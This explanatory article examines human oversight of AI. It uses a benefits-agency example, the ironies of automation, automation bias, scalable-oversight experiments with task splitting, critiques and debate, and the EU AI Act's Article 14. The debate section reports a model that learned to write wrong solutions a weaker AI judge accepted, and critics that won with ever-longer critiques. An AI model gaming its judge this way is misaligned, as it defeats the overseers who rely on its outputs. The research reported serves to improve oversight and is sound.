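# Operational monitoring and substantive judgment in human oversight of AI

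## What an overseer can check: that a system runs, and that its decisions are right

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system while an organisation uses it, and to step in when needed. Hospitals assign radiologists to check software that reads scans, and employers assign recruiters to check software that ranks applicants. Some laws now require human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act for uses it treats as high-risk. The person with this job is the overseer. The organisation that develops and supplies the system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. A hospital that buys scan-reading software from a software company is a deployer, and its overseers are usually its own staff.

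Operational monitoring means checking that an AI system is running, within its normal range and free of technical faults. Substantive judgment means assessing whether the system's decision is right on the facts, rules and values that apply to the case. Someone can be very good at one and nearly useless at the other, because monitoring requires knowing the software and how it usually behaves, while judgment requires knowing the field (such as medicine, benefits law or hiring) and having enough time to read the case. Rules that call for "human oversight" often don't specify which of the two is required, so a deployer can appoint an overseer in good faith and still have nobody who would notice a wrong decision.

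### A benefits agency with two overseers

Suppose a benefits agency handles 1,000 applications each working day, and an AI system recommends "grant" or "refuse" for each one. Of these recommendations, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, but nobody at the agency knows which 50.

A technician watches the system from a dashboard. The system has been up all day, the error log is empty, and the refusal rate is 30%, about the same as last month. As far as the technician can tell, everything is fine.

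One of that day's refusals went to an applicant whose bank statement shows a large deposit in March. The deposit was back pay from a former employer, and the agency's rules do not count a one-off payment of back pay as income. The system counted it as monthly income, which put the applicant over the limit. A benefits officer who knows the rule and reads the statement can find the mistake in a few minutes.

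The technician can't see it. On the dashboard it is one refusal among 300, processed in the normal time with no software failure. The refusal rate may not reveal it either. If 25 of the day's errors are wrong refusals and 25 are wrong grants, the system recommends refusal as often as a perfect system would. Access to the file would not help much, since the technician doesn't know the rule about arrears.

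The officer has a different blind spot. Suppose that over three months the system slowly gets worse, and the number of wrong recommendations rises from 50 a day to 60. An officer who reads 40 files a day used to meet two wrong ones on average and now meets between two and three, a change well inside ordinary day-to-day luck. The technician, with a chart of refusals by week and by type of household, has a better chance of seeing a line bend. (The chart won't settle whether the system got worse or the applicants changed. Someone has to read files to find that out.)

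*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example of the same division of labour, in which one overseer monitors a system's technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals evaluate individual outputs. These professionals are domain experts, meaning that they are qualified to make the decision without the system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction within monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted monitoring into six categories after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Their "operational" category is about infrastructure, meaning whether the system delivers a consistent level of service. Their "functionality" category is about whether the system continues to work as intended. An overseer's operational monitoring usually covers infrastructure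 and whatever parts of functionality, such as the chart of refusals, can be checked without knowing the right answers.

The rest of functionality monitoring does need right answers to compare against, and these are often late, costly or unavailable, according to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed. At the agency, a right answer exists only once somebody qualified has read the file. If the technician's dashboard shows a figure like "95% accurate", it comes from benefits officers or an appeal body judging cases one at a time, and their judgments may be months old.

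### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that a person may be unable to check a machine is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic control had taken over the routine work and an operator stayed on to watch it. The argument goes like this:

1. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the human operator.
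2. They then ask the operator to check that the automatic control is working effectively.
3. To check it, the operator must know what correct behaviour would look like. In complicated processes this takes special training or special displays.
4. Where engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, takes more dimensions into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules.
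5. That leaves a check from a distance, in which the operator asks whether the computer's decisions look "acceptable".
6. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate for the task, it is unclear whose decision should win when operator and computer disagree. The operator, Bainbridge concludes, has "an impossible task".

Monitoring only whether a system runs is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An industrial plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault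 is too large to control.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) restate the irony for AI. Because human experts are imperfect, developers build many AI systems to outperform them, and the same experts then oversee those systems. The paper gives some AI-based medical diagnostics as a typical case.

This applies to the benefits agency less than the word "impossible" suggests. The sixth step assumes that human judgment is inadequate for the task, but here it is mostly adequate. Officers decided these applications before the system arrived, and the agency bought the system for speed. An officer can check any recommendation by deciding the case afresh, without retracing how the system reached its answer. But a fresh decision takes about as long as it always did, which uses up the time the agency hoped to save. An officer without that time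 is back at step five, asking whether a recommendation looks acceptable.

The premise does hold for other kinds of output. If the system predicted which applicants would commit fraud next year, an officer could not tell from the file whether a prediction was right.

### What the word "oversight" covers

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, trying to agree on what human oversight is. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) records their discussions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues), which followed in spring 2026, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output,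 and intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" indicate that they should. The work is often distributed across several people or organisations. Oversight counts as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

"Operation and output" includes both of the agency's overseers in the definition, but other authors define oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues, a group that shares some members with the later one, hold that an overseer may also monitor system performance, but that this job is not part of human oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for what happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. On their usage, the officer who stops a wrong refusal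 before the letter goes out is exercising control.

All of these usages are acceptable, but if a contract or policy specifies only that "the deployer shall ensure human oversight", it could mean the technician, the officer or a yearly audit, depending on which usage the drafter had in mind. The broad definition is more useful for someone setting up oversight, provided they also write down who checks what.

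Gaube and colleagues offer a way to do that. They argue that oversight often needs at least three layers:

- *Real-time oversight* acts on single outputs before they do harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a specific patient. At the agency it is the officer with the arrears case.
- *Systemic oversight* looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. Their example is a designer who watches for drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs, and eventually retrains the model. At the agency the technician's charts belong here.
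- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. The agency might have a lawyer who checks that refusal letters give the reasons that the law demands.

The real-time layer can involve both monitoring and judgment, and so can the systemic layer. A technician who restarts a crashed server is working in real time but makes no judgment about benefits. Retraining the system to treat arrears correctly is systemic work, but someone who knows the arrears rule has to guide it.

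Overseers in different layers also have to communicate. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers who refer a risk to another layer when they cannot fix it themselves. At the agency, an officer who meets a third arrears mistake in a fortnight could report the pattern. The technician, who would not otherwise know what to search for, could then pull every recent refusal in which the applicant had a single large deposit. Officers could read those files, which they would not have found on their own.

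Splitting the work can make it unclear who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and wrote down their roles. The same could easily happen at the agency, where a technician might assume that officers are catching the wrong decisions while officers assume that someone technical has confirmed the system's accuracy.

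### Three aims, each harder than the last

An overseer also needs to know what success would be. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims in rising order of difficulty.

*Handover* means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. If the agency's system goes down, officers decide applications by hand. Operational monitoring is well suited to spotting an outage, but less suited to spotting a file that the system should never have handled. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, warns that systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits. It gives the example of a welfare-eligibility system, which should alert a human when income records conflict with the income that an applicant declared. The system will do so only if its designers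 built in a way to detect the conflict and pass the file on.

*Error detection* means noticing that the system has behaved inadequately and deciding whether to override it by rejecting or changing its output. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this overseer can detect it, and whether the available interventions work. An officer can detect the arrears mistake from the bank statement but not from a one-line summary.

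*Synergy* is the most demanding. The overseer must correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged often enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. The overseer's own mistakes therefore count too. An officer who corrects 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations but changes 30 of the 950 right ones to wrong ones still leaves the agency with 50 wrong decisions.

A deployer that promises "a human in the loop" may mean any of these. Applicants probably imagine the second or third, but a technician alone can provide only part of the first.

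### Before, during and after a decision

Human oversight can happen at different times. In the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists several forms of human involvement, including approving the system's output, monitoring with the power to intervene, and examining a result after someone contests it. Monitoring may cover every output or only a sample.

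In review before a decision takes effect, a benefits officer confirms or changes each recommendation before the agency sends its letter. The applicant with the back pay never learns that anything went wrong. In supervision of a running process, letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches the flow, pulls out odd files and can halt the system. Any wrong refusal the supervisor doesn't pull out takes effect. In a later audit, officers might re-decide a sample of last month's files. They may well find the back-pay mistake, and the agency can repair the system and reopen cases, but the applicant has already gone a month without the money.

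The EDPS thinks real-time oversight may matter most, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. It accepts that agencies with high volumes of decisions may have to review only a sample, but warns that reviewers then see a decision only when it may already have caused harm, and that people whose files fall outside the sample may be affected by errors that nobody finds.

Early review does little good, though, if the reviewer isn't judging the decision. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve an output that the computer has already determined, and call this a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. An officer who confirms a whole queue of recommendations after checking only that each form is complete has done operational monitoring at the one point when judgment could have prevented harm to the applicant. The only substantive judgment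 in such a case may come from a late audit by someone who reads the whole file.

Manheim and Homewood note that reviewing logs for past errors is effective only if the procedure can identify what happened. If the agency's log holds only the recommendation, the processing time and a fault code, an auditor cannot find the arrears mistake, because that also requires the bank statement.

### Automation bias

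An officer may have the right knowledge, the full file and the power to change the outcome, and still wave the wrong refusal through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error:

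- A *commission error* is following wrong advice. The officer sees "refuse" at the top of the file, skims the bank statement and confirms.
- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The system raises no warning about a missing document, so the officer never looks for the document.

Technicians can also make omission errors, by taking an empty error log as proof that nothing is wrong. An officer who stops reading files is no longer judging decisions but doing operational monitoring, checking that a recommendation has arrived and resembles the usual ones. The officer does this without the charts that technicians have.

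The AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the Act's wording legally expedient but scientifically simplified. They also expect it to be hard to prove that the bias occurred in a given case, because for many decisions it is difficult to establish what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been.

How often people agree with a system doesn't show whether they are checking its recommendations. An officer at the agency who checked everything perfectly would still agree with 950 recommendations out of 1,000. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Careful officers using a good system could produce that rate, but so could officers who had stopped checking.

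## Working out which errors an overseer could see

Before a deployer switches a system on, it can work out which of the system's errors its overseers would have any chance of noticing. It lists the ways the system can fail and answers four questions about each:

- What sign would show that the failure had happened?
- Who can read that sign?
- How long does that take?
- Could a machine check for it instead?

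The list can start from the provider's documentation, past appeals and the memories of staff who did the work before the system was introduced. One person is unlikely to know enough to finish it. Gaube and colleagues filled in a longer template of this kind for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that good answers required people who do the task as well as people who know the technology and its governance.

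For the benefits agency, the result might look like this:

| Failure | Sign that shows it | Who can read the sign | Time needed | Could a machine check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Recommendations stop arriving | Anyone, usually the technician | Minutes | Yes, with an alarm |
| Stale input data: the feed of wage records stopped updating in February | The date of the newest record, or a payslip that disagrees with the system's figure | The technician for the date, an officer for the payslip | Minutes, once someone looks | Yes, by comparing dates |
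| Drift | The refusal rate moves, perhaps for one type of household | The technician sees the movement, and officers find the cause | Weeks to collect enough cases, then days of reading | The movement, yes; the cause, no |
| One wrong output: back pay counted as monthly income | A line in the bank statement | A benefits officer with the whole file | Minutes for one file; 25 officers to read all 1,000 every day | Only after someone has written a check for back pay |
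| Correct output under a bad rule | Appeals that fail but keep coming, with the same hardship in each | Officers notice the pattern; policy staff or lawmakers can change the rule | Months | No, though it can count the people affected |
| Contested value judgment: does this applicant face "exceptional hardship"? | Two qualified officers read the same file and disagree | Nobody alone; a panel or tribunal can settle it | Hours to months | No, though it can flag the disagreement |

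If the technician is the only overseer, the agency would catch outages and stale data, and would notice drift but be unable to explain it. Nobody would notice the other failures. The agency should automate any check a machine could do, because people are bad at watching for rare events.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task with three preconditions: the information must be available to the overseer, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. With the stale wage records, any of the three could fail. The date of the newest record may be in a database that the technician never opens. It may be on the dashboard, but in small type among forty other figures. Or the technician may read "28 February" and assume that wage data always arrives a month late. Training the technician to "be vigilant" fixes none of these problems. The first requires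 showing the date, the second requires an alert, and the third requires writing down how fresh the data should be.

A bad rule needs different handling from a wrong output. Suppose the agency's rules did count back pay as income. The refusal would then be correct, even if an officer thought it unjust. If the officer overrode it anyway, the applicant would get money that an identical applicant with a different officer would not. The officer can do more good by reporting the rule to someone who can change it.

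The table covers only what overseers could notice. To find out what they do notice, the agency has to test them, for instance by hiding known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real cases.

### Four kinds of correctness

Who can spot an error, and when, depends on what makes the output correct in the first place.

*A program can check some outputs.* It can confirm that the sums in an award add up, or that a payment is below the legal maximum. The back-pay mistake is almost checkable in this way, since the rule is written down and the deposit is on the statement, but an officer has to read the statement until somebody gives the program a way to recognise back pay.

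*Some errors are known only later.* When a lender's system predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, the lender finds out over the next few years whether they do. Even then, a single default doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If the system correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% chance of defaulting, about five will default, and lending to those five was still reasonable. The lender can use outcomes to check the system's forecasts across many loans, but an overseer reviewing one application can judge only whether the forecast fits the evidence.

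*Some errors are never observed.* Suppose the lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 200, and that 40 of the 800 later default. The system was right about 760 of its approvals. But nobody lent to the other 200, so the number who would have repaid could be anything from zero to 200, and the system's accuracy could be anything from 76% to 96%. Waiting longer doesn't narrow the range. The lender could narrow it by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would refuse, and accepting the losses.

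*Some are normative*, meaning that they are right or wrong by a standard that people have to choose. Examples include whether caring for a sick relative counts as "exceptional hardship" and whether a lender may consider an applicant's postcode. An overseer can tell whether an output fits the standard the organisation has adopted, but more data about the applicant won't establish that the standard is right.

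A single loan decision can involve an affordability calculation, a forecast that the lender can check only if it makes the loan, and a choice about which facts are fair to use. When a provider quotes an accuracy figure, the deployer should ask which part of the decision the figure describes and where the correct answers used to measure it came from.

### Computer-checked proofs

The clearest case of mechanical checking is in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check it. In *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, Subramanian (2026) describes the design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs nobody needs to trust. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement is proved, and a reader doesn't have to follow the argument or know who wrote it.

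Somebody still has to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, even though it has no proof.

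Someone would notice that slip as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A statement that is true but weaker than its author intended is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no number meets both conditions.

A milder case occurred on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the Lean files as part of the release. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper's headline result concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. A reviewer who checked only that each paper had a Lean file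 that compiled would have passed all 38. That reviewer would have done operational monitoring, when judging whether the code states the main theorem requires substantive judgment.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable.

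The mechanical part can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores.

The benefits agency could borrow this arrangement. Its lawyers could write the eligibility rules as code, and a program could check every decision against the code and catch each departure from it. But if the code counted every deposit as income, the program would confirm the back-pay refusal every time. So the agency would need someone who knows benefits law to read the code slowly, and again whenever the law or the code changed.

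### Systems that outperform the available experts

In the agency's case, somebody on the staff could do the task without the system. For some systems, that is no longer true. GPQA is a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, experts with PhDs answer about 65% of the questions correctly, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%.

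Suppose one of those experts oversees that model on 1,000 questions and, for simplicity, that their mistakes are unrelated. The model gets 60 questions wrong, and the expert knows the right answer to about 39 of them. The model gets the other 940 right, but the expert would get about 329 of those wrong. An expert who overrides the model at every disagreement therefore fixes about 39 answers and spoils about 329, and one who never overrides it contributes nothing. To be useful, the expert has to pick out the 39 from at least 368 disagreements.

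Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and AI errors overlap on tasks where the two are closer in accuracy. They gave 3,957 questions to 416 online raters, on tasks that included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive behaviour and false claims. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would score 78.0%.

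Nobody has found a good way to work out which errors an overseer could see. Shi and colleagues used confidence scores to choose between the person's answer and the model's, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below using the better of the two sources.

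Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. Three of the main ideas are to split the task into smaller parts, have an AI criticise the output, and have two AIs debate it.

### Splitting the task

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives an example of an output that is too big to check whole. An AI mediator reads the opinions of 1,000 people and writes a statement for the group. It would be hard to tell whether the statement rests on opinions that nobody expressed. Task splitting breaks the job into smaller and smaller jobs until a person can reliably oversee each one. One such job might be to compare a single sentence of the statement with the twenty contributions it draws on.

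Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into subtasks and answered them, and people supplied their own answers wherever the model was unsure. The model then combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on a very hard general exam, although each figure is based on a few dozen questions at most. Accuracy did not rise on three sets of deception questions. The researchers suspect that the model divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

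A bad split is hard for the overseer to notice, because every subtask can have a correct answer even if none of them addresses the problem. At the agency, a system might split a refusal into "Is the form complete?", "Is the deposit larger than the limit?" and "Is the arithmetic right?". An officer could answer yes to all three and never consider whether the deposit was income.

Shi and colleagues tried a more elaborate version with Google's Gemini and found a different weakness. The model filled in most of the subtasks itself. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge it supplied 96% of the answers, and 86.5% of sessions left nothing blank for the person to do. Overall human accuracy rose a little, to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, people were right only 21.8% of the time, against 36.2% for people with no help. (The comparison is observational, so some of the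 difference may have causes other than the assistance.)

Splitting a hard task into parts also has a theoretical limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when a hard task calls for judgment, some of its parts will too, and experts will disagree about those parts. Splitting is still worth doing if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but someone must then combine the parts, which is difficult when the uncertainties are connected. Suppose an overseer is 95% sure of each of ten parts, and the conclusion needs all ten. If the possible mistakes are unrelated, the overseer should be about 60% sure of the conclusion. If all ten parts depend on one shared assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the figure is 95%. The overseer may be unable to tell which case applies.

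### Showing alternatives and critiques

A simpler way to help overseers is to show them more than one answer. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the low-confidence questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, accuracy improved by 5.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

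Shi and colleagues showed three candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't just follow the candidate it rated highest. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people's accuracy was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without them. If the raters' answers had replaced the model's, this would be a fall in the catch rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. Overall accuracy hardly moved (61.7% against 62.5%), so a deployer who tracked only that number would have missed the change. Perhaps most worrying for anyone setting up oversight, people recognised 81.2% of the detailed unsafe plans with the candidates and 89.7% without help.

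A critique gives the overseer a specific objection to check. An AI critic might write, "The March deposit appears to be back pay, which the rules exclude", and the officer could check this against the statement. In 2022 experiments, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when critiques help weaker AI models judge solutions. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

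In the other two pairings, neither condition held. When one of the judges reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. The judge had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead, as a busy person might. With only five pairings, the explanation is still a hypothesis, but a deployer could test for both conditions before giving critiques to its own overseers. It could also save some money by stopping after one critique, because more rounds of argument added no measurable further benefit.

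People can also miss errors when they have good leads to follow. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question came with an answer from GPT-4, and three quarters of these answers were right. Participants researched each answer online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also had a list, written by the model, of things to look up. Where the model's answer was wrong, experts thought at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Yet participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. After their research, both groups were also more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

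### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. If so, the judge would need only enough knowledge to follow the exchange. In experiments up to 2024, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and helped less reliably when everyone had the same information.

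*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single copy. The single copy did the most damage when it argued for the wrong side and the judge had started out right. About half of those judges gave up the correct answer.

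Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Combining several judges' separate verdicts in a vote that gave confident verdicts more weight raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other afterwards added nothing. If these results hold up elsewhere, a review panel could easily apply them by collecting votes before it meets.

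These improvements are real, but the comparison makes debate look better than it should. An adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time is a good test of whether people can resist persuasion, but a poor stand-in for a deployed system, which is usually right and whose overseer can always accept what it says. On the questions that Carro and colleagues used, five leading AI models scored between 85% and 93% when asked directly, without a debate. A person who wanted correct answers would have done much better by asking a model than by judging a debate. The argument for debate has to be that the overseer can't assume the model is honest, and in that case 57.6% accuracy on questions with two possible answers is only a modest safeguard.

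Recchia and colleagues ran a version with the more realistic comparison. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time and let them question it for as long as they liked. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. That may be more useful than a gain in overall accuracy for an overseer whose main job is catching errors.

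Using a weaker AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but reduced that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debater can also learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without an opponent, the model being trained learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers trained a critic against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, but only if the critiques were limited in length. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes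 left the critic too little room to explain its objection properly.

So a deployer might reasonably give its overseers a short, independent critique and check that they follow it up. The evidence doesn't support appointing an overseer who can't judge the task and expecting any of these aids to compensate.

### When nobody can judge

For some failures, the honest entry under "who can read the sign" will be "nobody". The deployer then has three options.

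An organization can limit a system to outputs that somebody can check. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's governance committee limits a scan-reading system to certain groups of patients. The benefits agency could let its system handle applications that depend on wages and savings, and send every hardship claim straight to an officer. If it had a model that predicted fraud, it could use the predictions only to choose which files officers read first, and add some files at random. Officers would then judge the evidence of fraud in the file, which they can do, and the random files would show how much fraud the model overlooks. Limiting the system costs money, because the agency automates less work than it wanted to.

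Having an institution decide suits value judgments, where people disagree about the standard. A legislature, a tribunal or a panel with public rules can define exceptional hardship. Its decision may not be the wisest one, but the body has the authority to make it, and applicants can challenge it. Officers can then check outputs against that definition, so part of the contested question becomes an ordinary one. An institution can't make a prediction true by ruling on it, but it can decide how many mistaken refusals are tolerable and who compensates the people affected, which at least takes that choice away from whoever set the system's threshold.

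Alternatively, the agency can decide not to deploy the system. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may sometimes be unable to oversee an AI system, and warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Suppose the agency wanted to stop payments to anyone its model predicted would commit fraud next year. An officer couldn't check that prediction against the file. Waiting wouldn't help either, because a person who receives no payments has no chance to claim them honestly. Requiring an officer to sign each decision would give the agency someone to blame without protecting the applicant.

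## What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act is the first European law with a general requirement for human oversight of AI. Enqvist (2023) noted this in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, when the Act was still a proposal. The requirement covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first group has sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job interview. The second consists of products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already regulated, such as medical devices. The benefits agency's system would belong to the first group, and most hospital software that reads scans would belong to the second. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

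The most relevant articles are Article 14, which sets out what a provider's system must allow overseers to do, and Article 26, which sets out whom a deployer must appoint as overseers. Neither applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They are a mixture of monitoring, judgment and power to act:

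| What the overseer must be able to do | Type | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Monitoring | The technician notices that refusals of single parents have doubled |
| Stay aware of automation bias | An attitude that protects judgment | An officer knows how tempting it is to confirm "refuse" without reading the file |
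| Interpret the output correctly | A first step in judgment | An officer knows that a score of 82 means "resembles files that officers refused", not "82% likely to be right" |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act | An officer changes "refuse" to "grant" |
| Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely | Power to act | The technician halts the system because its wage records are out of date |

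Interpreting the output comes closest to judging it, but an officer can interpret an output correctly without being able to tell whether it is right. Suppose the system's message is "refuse: monthly income above the limit", with the March deposit highlighted. An officer could understand the reason for the refusal, and which line of the bank statement it was based on, and still not know that back pay doesn't count as income. That takes knowledge of benefits law, which Article 14(4) doesn't mention. A technician trained to recognize automation bias will distrust the refusal a little more, but will be no better able to tell whether it is wrong.

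Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that makes the five abilities possible, but it places no duty on the overseer.

### Must an overseer be able to recognise a wrong decision?

None of the five points expressly requires an overseer to be able to tell a right output from a wrong one. On a narrow reading, a deployer could appoint someone who understands the software, watches its charts and has an override button. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contractual penalties for failed oversight, comes close to this reading when it describes Article 14 as requiring that a human "be able to override", not that a human be present.

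The phrase "unexpected performance" is a weak objection to the narrow reading, even though a wrong refusal may seem unexpected, because providers have to document how accurate they expect their systems to be. If the benefits system's documentation gives an accuracy of 95%, the agency should expect 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and a technician who compares the system with its documentation would find nothing to report.

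The Act's rule on biometric identification also gives the narrow reading some support. If cameras at a stadium match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, Article 14(5) bars the stadium from acting on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The legislators therefore knew how to require people to check whether an individual output is right, and they didn't require this for benefits, credit or hiring.

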